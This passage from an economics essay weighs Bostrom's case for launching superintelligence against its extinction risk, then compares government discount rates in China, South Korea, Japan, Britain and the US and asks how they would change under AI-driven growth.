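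Bostrom notes that the risk in his models can stand for the share of the population expected to die. If so, under the simplest model, a launch certain to kill 96% of people alive now would be worthwhile as long as the rest lived for 1,400 years, because average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 56. Hardly anyone would think this acceptable. Adding up years of life leaves out how they are distributed and whether the victims agreed to the risk.

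Haggstrom suspects that most ordinary people, if asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000, would reject even 1%. He thinks nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and he criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. Bostrom answered a similar complaint by saying that a surgical patient makes the final decision but can still use an analysis of the risks. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but the patient risks only her own life, while whoever launches superintelligence risks everyone's.

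Other critics object that superintelligence is not the only route to much longer lives. Bostrom accepts that better medicine would justify waiting. He calculates that if people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, they would lose less from waiting 50 years than they now lose from waiting ten. But he does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is without superintelligence, and the case for speed depends heavily on that probability.

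Most people may not get to decide how much extinction risk to accept for faster growth. Growiec and Prettner expect that a few political leaders or heads of AI companies will probably make the choice. These people may be unusually willing to risk extinction, or may feel that competition leaves them no alternative.

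## Discount rates set by governments of fast-growing economies

People in several Asian economies have already become many times richer within one lifetime. China's output per person grew by almost 9% a year between 1980 and 2010, which made the average person about 13 times richer. South Korea and Japan had similar booms earlier. Planners in such countries have to weigh present costs against benefits to much richer successors. With ρ at 1% and η at 1.5, the Ramsey rule gives them a discount rate of 13% or more. Hardly any government has used a rate that high, and the clearest exception, the Philippines, was growing slowly when it did.

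### What the manuals prescribe

A government can base its discount rate on the opportunity cost of capital, which is what the money would have earned elsewhere, or on social time preference, usually using the Ramsey rule. *Theory and Practice in the Choice of Social Discount Rate*, a survey by Zhuang, Liang and colleagues (2007), reports that India and Pakistan used 12% and the Philippines 15%, all based on the opportunity cost of capital. Most rich countries used between 3% and 7%, and many of them based their rates on social time preference.

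China bases its discount rate on both time preference and the return on capital. The National Development and Reform Commission, its main planning agency, issued the current manual, *Inform on Economic Assessment Method and Parameter of Construction Projects*, with the Ministry of Construction in July 2006. Planners estimated time preference at 4.5% to 6% and the return on capital at 9% to 11%, according to Zhuang and colleagues, and chose a discount rate of 8%, with a lower rate for long projects. *建设项目经济评价参数研究* ("Research on parameters for the economic evaluation of construction projects") reports that many Chinese economists would rely mainly on the return on capital.

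South Korea's feasibility studies used discount rates of at least 10% until 1999, when the government introduced a common system of preliminary studies. The Korea Development Institute (KDI), a government think tank, first set the rate at 7.5%, derived from the shadow price of capital. It lowered the rate to 6.5% in 2004 and to 5.5% in 2008. For the 2008 cut, KDI's *General Guidelines for Preliminary Feasibility Studies* switched to the Ramsey rule, which gave a range of 5.0% to 5.5%.

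Japan adopted its 4% rate about thirty years after its boom ended, so we can learn little from it about how to plan during a boom. The infrastructure ministry treats the rate as an opportunity cost of capital and judges it from the real yield on government bonds. In its 2023 review, *社会的割引率の見直し* ("Review of the social discount rate"), the ministry decided against the Ramsey rule because it did not know enough about how to apply the rule.

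The World Bank and the Asian Development Bank long used discount rates of 10% to 12% for every country, regardless of its growth rate. The Asian Development Bank normally accepted projects that returned at least 12% and rejected those that returned less than 10%. Projects in between had to offer benefits that the calculation had left out. The bank lowered its standard minimum return to 9% in 2017. The World Bank moved to the Ramsey rule in 2016, which it took to imply a 6% rate for a country with 3% growth and higher rates for countries that grow faster.

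### Adopted rates beside Ramsey rates

The table compares adopted rates with the Ramsey rate at a ρ of 1% and an η of 1.5. The growth figures are rounded averages of growth in output per person over roughly the previous ten years. An error of half a percentage point in growth would change the Ramsey rate by 0.75 points.

| Country and date | Adopted rate | Stated basis | Growth per person | Ramsey rate |
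|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2006 | 8% | Both | 9% | 14.5% |
| South Korea, 1999 | 7.5% | Shadow price of capital | 6% | 10% |
| South Korea, 2004 | 6.5% | New estimate after interest rates and growth fell | 5.5% | 9.3% |
| South Korea, 2008 | 5.5% | Time preference | 4.5% | 7.8% |
| India, 2007 | 12% | Return on capital | 4.5% | 7.8% |
| Philippines, 2007 | 15% | Return on capital | 2% | 4% |
| Pakistan, 2007 | 12% | Return on capital | 2% | 4% |
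| Japan, early 2000s | 4% | Return on capital, judged from bond yields | 1% | 2.5% |
| United Kingdom, 2003 | 3.5% | Time preference | 2% | 4% |
| United States, 1992 | 7% | Return on capital | 2% | 4% |

Among the developing countries, the fastest grower had the lowest rate and the slowest growers had the highest. Zhuang and colleagues attribute the high rates to scarce capital, weak banks, distorted markets and poor access to foreign loans, all of which make public money expensive. The 15% rate in the Philippines therefore shows that its planners thought a peso spent on a dam could earn 15% elsewhere, and is not evidence that they expected descendants to be rich or cared little about them.

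China and South Korea are the better test, because they grew fast and set discount rates well below the Ramsey rate. One reason for the gap is that the Ramsey rule depends on future growth, whereas the table uses past growth. South Korea's growth was slowing, and its output per person grew by only about 2.7% a year in the decade after 2008. That implies a Ramsey rate of 5%, slightly below the 5.5% that KDI chose. Slowing growth doesn't explain the gap in China, which grew almost as fast in the decade after 2006 as in the decade before. Chinese household consumption grew more slowly than output, perhaps by 7% a year, but even that implies a Ramsey rate of 11.5%.

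The rest of the gap may come from η. Using South Korean data on consumption and asset returns, Song (2017), *Revisiting Social Discount Rates for Public Investment*, estimated an η of about 0.76 and a ρ of about 2.3%. With these values, the Ramsey rates for the three South Korean rows become 6.9%, 6.5% and 5.7%, very close to the rates KDI adopted. For China, *Determining a Discount Rate for Pharmacoeconomic Evaluations in China* uses an η of 0.75 and a ρ of 2%. At 9% growth, these values give a Ramsey rate of 8.75%, not far from the official 8%.

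If η is about 0.75, the case against sacrifice is much weaker. With fifty years of 10% growth, a dollar given up today would have to bring descendants just over $40 to break even, instead of $1,800. But Song's model failed a standard statistical test of its assumptions, and the planners had mostly reached their rates by other methods, so some of the agreement may be coincidence.

### Whether rates fell as growth slowed

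South Korea cut its discount rate, and KDI gives slower growth and low interest rates as reasons. KDI also wanted to take more account of less developed regions, and it lowered the rate in steps to avoid sudden changes. A benefit of 100 won in thirty years had a present value of about 6 won at the old 10% rate and about 20 won at 5.5%.

Song called in 2017 for a further cut in the discount rate of at least one percentage point, based partly on a time preference rate that falls from 3.2% in 2001–2005 to 1.2% in 2031–2035. The second figure is lower than Song's own ρ of 2.3%, which is impossible while the economy is growing. Song seems to have combined a quarterly ρ with yearly growth, and correcting this would raise both figures by about 1.7 percentage points. There was still a case for a cut after this correction, because the return on private capital had been only about 3% since 2005. The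 government lowered the discount rate to 4.5% later that year.

China's 8% discount rate seems to have stayed in place, although growth has roughly halved since 2006. Wang, Li and colleagues (2007), who helped to write the manual, say in *Explanation on the 3rd Edition of "Construction Projects Economic Evaluation Method and Parameter"* that officials must update its parameters periodically. Li (2025), in *Empirical Research on the Social Discount Rate and Related Indicators*, describes a proposal for lower rates on distant benefits. The rate would start at 6% to 8% for the first ten years and fall in steps to 2% for benefits 51 to 100 years away. A yuan in a hundred years would then be worth about a seventh of a yuan today, compared with 1/2,200 at a steady 8%.

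Elsewhere the link between growth and discount rates is weak. The Philippines cut its rate from 15% to 10% in 2016, after its growth had sped up. Britain's rate fell from 10% in 1969 to 3.5% in 2003, mainly because the Treasury stopped basing it on the return on capital.

Japan kept its official discount rate at 4% even though the real yield on ten-year government bonds averaged 0.87% between 2008 and 2017, according to MLIT's *費用便益マニュアル改訂について* ("On revising the cost-benefit manual"). In parliament, supporters of a cut said it would help the country prepare for disasters. One argument against a cut was that it would be an easy way to lower the standard for public works. The ministry's advisers admitted in 2023 that 4% no longer suited current conditions, but they kept it so that new projects would remain comparable with old ones. They proposed also showing results at other rates.

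### How much these countries saved

Discount rates for public projects apply to only a small part of what a country saves. According to national accounts, Japan saved about 40% of its output around 1970, and South Korea saved a similar share in the late 1980s. India was saving more than a third by 2007, and China about half by 2008. The United States has usually saved around a fifth.

High returns could justify some of this. Song estimates that in South Korea in the early 1970s, an extra unit of private capital produced more than 16% of its value a year, and an extra unit of roads, ports and other public infrastructure more than 30%. Growth per person was about 8%, so the Ramsey hurdle was 13%. After subtracting 2.5% a year for wear, as Song does, the return on private investment was just above the hurdle. If capital wore out at 5% a year, the return was below it. The return on infrastructure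 was well above the hurdle in either case. By 2000 the figure for private capital had fallen to 6%, and more saving for richer descendants was much harder to justify.

China's saving looks worse by this standard. Its planners estimated the return on capital at 9% to 11%, below the Ramsey rate of 14.5%. A yuan invested at 10% for thirty years grows to about 20 yuan, but with the economy growing at 9%, it would have to reach 77 yuan to make up for the investor's sacrifice. About three quarters of its value to society is lost. With an η of 0.75 and a ρ of 2%, it would need to reach only 14 yuan, so the investment does good overall. Anyone who accepts an η of 1.5 should therefore conclude that China saved far too much, unless its returns were much higher than its planners believed.

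Chinese families had other reasons to save. Bank deposits often paid less than inflation in the 2000s, so high returns can't have attracted their money. Many families lacked adequate pensions or health insurance and were saving for old age and illness. Parents also had fewer children to feed and fewer to support them later. Spending habits may also take years to catch up with a rapidly rising income.

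State policy also mattered. Chinese state-owned companies kept most of their profits instead of paying them out, and state banks lent households' low-interest deposits to industry. South Korea's governments restricted consumer credit during its boom and steered loans to exporters.

These causes are hard to separate because they all operated at once. India reached a high saving rate without a one-child policy, so a high saving rate doesn't require strict population control, but India's birth rate was falling too.

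### Whether this was a sacrifice for richer descendants

Much of the sacrifice was for the savers' own later years. A Chinese worker who was 25 in 1980 turned 65 in 2020, when output per person was more than 20 times higher. Like the medical student with the aunt, such a worker was moving money from a poor youth to a rich old age. People who were already 60 in 1980 mostly didn't live to see the boom, so the consumption they gave up was a gift to richer people.

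Living standards also rose quickly even while the country saved half its output, so people sacrificed only relative to what they could have consumed. Many of them did not choose the sacrifice. If a family accepted low interest because it had nowhere else to put its money, that does not mean it judged that its grandchildren deserved a share, so its saving is weak evidence about η and no evidence that the transfer was fair.

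The Asian booms also differ from the case where sacrifice is hardest to justify, in which descendants will be rich whatever people do now. South Korea had little capital in 1970, and its people later became rich partly because earlier workers had paid for roads, ports and factories. The booms are therefore a better guide to an AI boom that requires huge numbers of machines than to one driven by cheap software.

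### Current British and American rules

The British Treasury's 3.5% is a Ramsey rate with a time preference of 1.5%, an η of 1 and growth of 2%. MLIT traces the time preference to a survey of researchers whose median answer was 0.5%, to which the Treasury added a percentage point for unpredictable disasters. MLIT also suspects that the Treasury kept η at 1 for consistency with its 2003 guidance, although a review of the evidence had pointed to 1.5, which would have given a rate of 4.5%. Under the 2003 guidance, the rate fell to 3% after thirty years and eventually to 1% for effects more than 300 years away.

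American agencies use two discount rates, 3% and 7%. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Discounting for Public Policy* (2017) describes the requirement to calculate every result at both. The 3% rate reflects how consumers value the future, and the 7% rate reflects what firms could earn. In November 2023, the Biden administration replaced this guidance with a version that had a central rate of 2% and used the shadow price of capital instead of the 7% rate, as *Circular A-4* (2025) explains. The new rules applied to proposed regulations from March 2024 and to all other final regulations from January 2025. The government withdrew them in February 2025 and restored the 3% and 7% rates, as *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* reports.

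The choice of rate matters even over moderate periods. A million dollars in thirty years is worth about $360,000 today at the British rate, $410,000 and $130,000 at the American rates, and $550,000 at the abandoned 2%.

### Lives and health

Britain discounts effects on life and health at 1.5%, leaving out the wealth term. Under American guidance, agencies should discount health effects at the same rate as money. Some agencies make up for this by raising the value of a statistical life over time. The Department of Transportation, for example, raises it in proportion to incomes.

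If incomes grow by 2% a year, a life saved in fifty years gets about 61% of the weight of one saved today at the American 3% rate, but only 9% at the 7% rate. In Britain it gets just under half. American officials can therefore give future lives more weight than British officials do, or far less, depending on which rate they emphasise.

If growth exploded and agencies raised the discount rate to match, increasing the monetary value placed on a life in proportion to incomes would still leave future lives undervalued. At 10% growth, with η at 1.5 and ρ at 1%, a life saved in fifty years would get about a twelfth of its proper weight.

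China uses a lower rate for medicines than for construction. Its 2020 guidelines for drug evaluation recommend 5%. *Determining a Discount Rate for Pharmacoeconomic Evaluations in China* proposes lowering this to 4.46% for 2026 to 2040, based on a forecast that consumption per person will grow by only 3.45% a year. More than half of the proposed rate is the wealth term, which is appropriate for discounting the money a drug costs or saves. For the healthy years a drug adds, the British reasoning would leave only the ρ of 2%, unless officials also let the price of a healthy year rise with income.

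### Rates for AI-driven growth

No government seems to have changed its discount rate because it expects AI to speed up growth. Most of the recent revisions have lowered the rate, and the South Korean and Chinese arguments for lower rates are based on the assumption that growth will keep slowing.

If growth did explode, the effect on the discount rate would differ greatly between manuals. The British formula would give 11.5% at 10% growth, and the World Bank's method would also produce a much higher rate. Japan's ministry would have a reason to raise its rate only if bond yields rose, which they might not. The American rates are fixed until someone rewrites the guidance.

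Governments would probably be slow to raise their discount rates if growth accelerated. South Korea took nine years to lower its rate by two points, and Japan has not changed its rate for about twenty years. If Britain kept its 3.5% rate through a long period of 10% growth, it would value a pound of extra consumption in thirty years at 36 pence, while the Treasury's own formula would value it at about 4 pence. Officials would then approve too many projects whose only benefit was to make rich people slightly richer. The weight given to future lives would not change, because the 1.5% rate applied to them contains no growth term.
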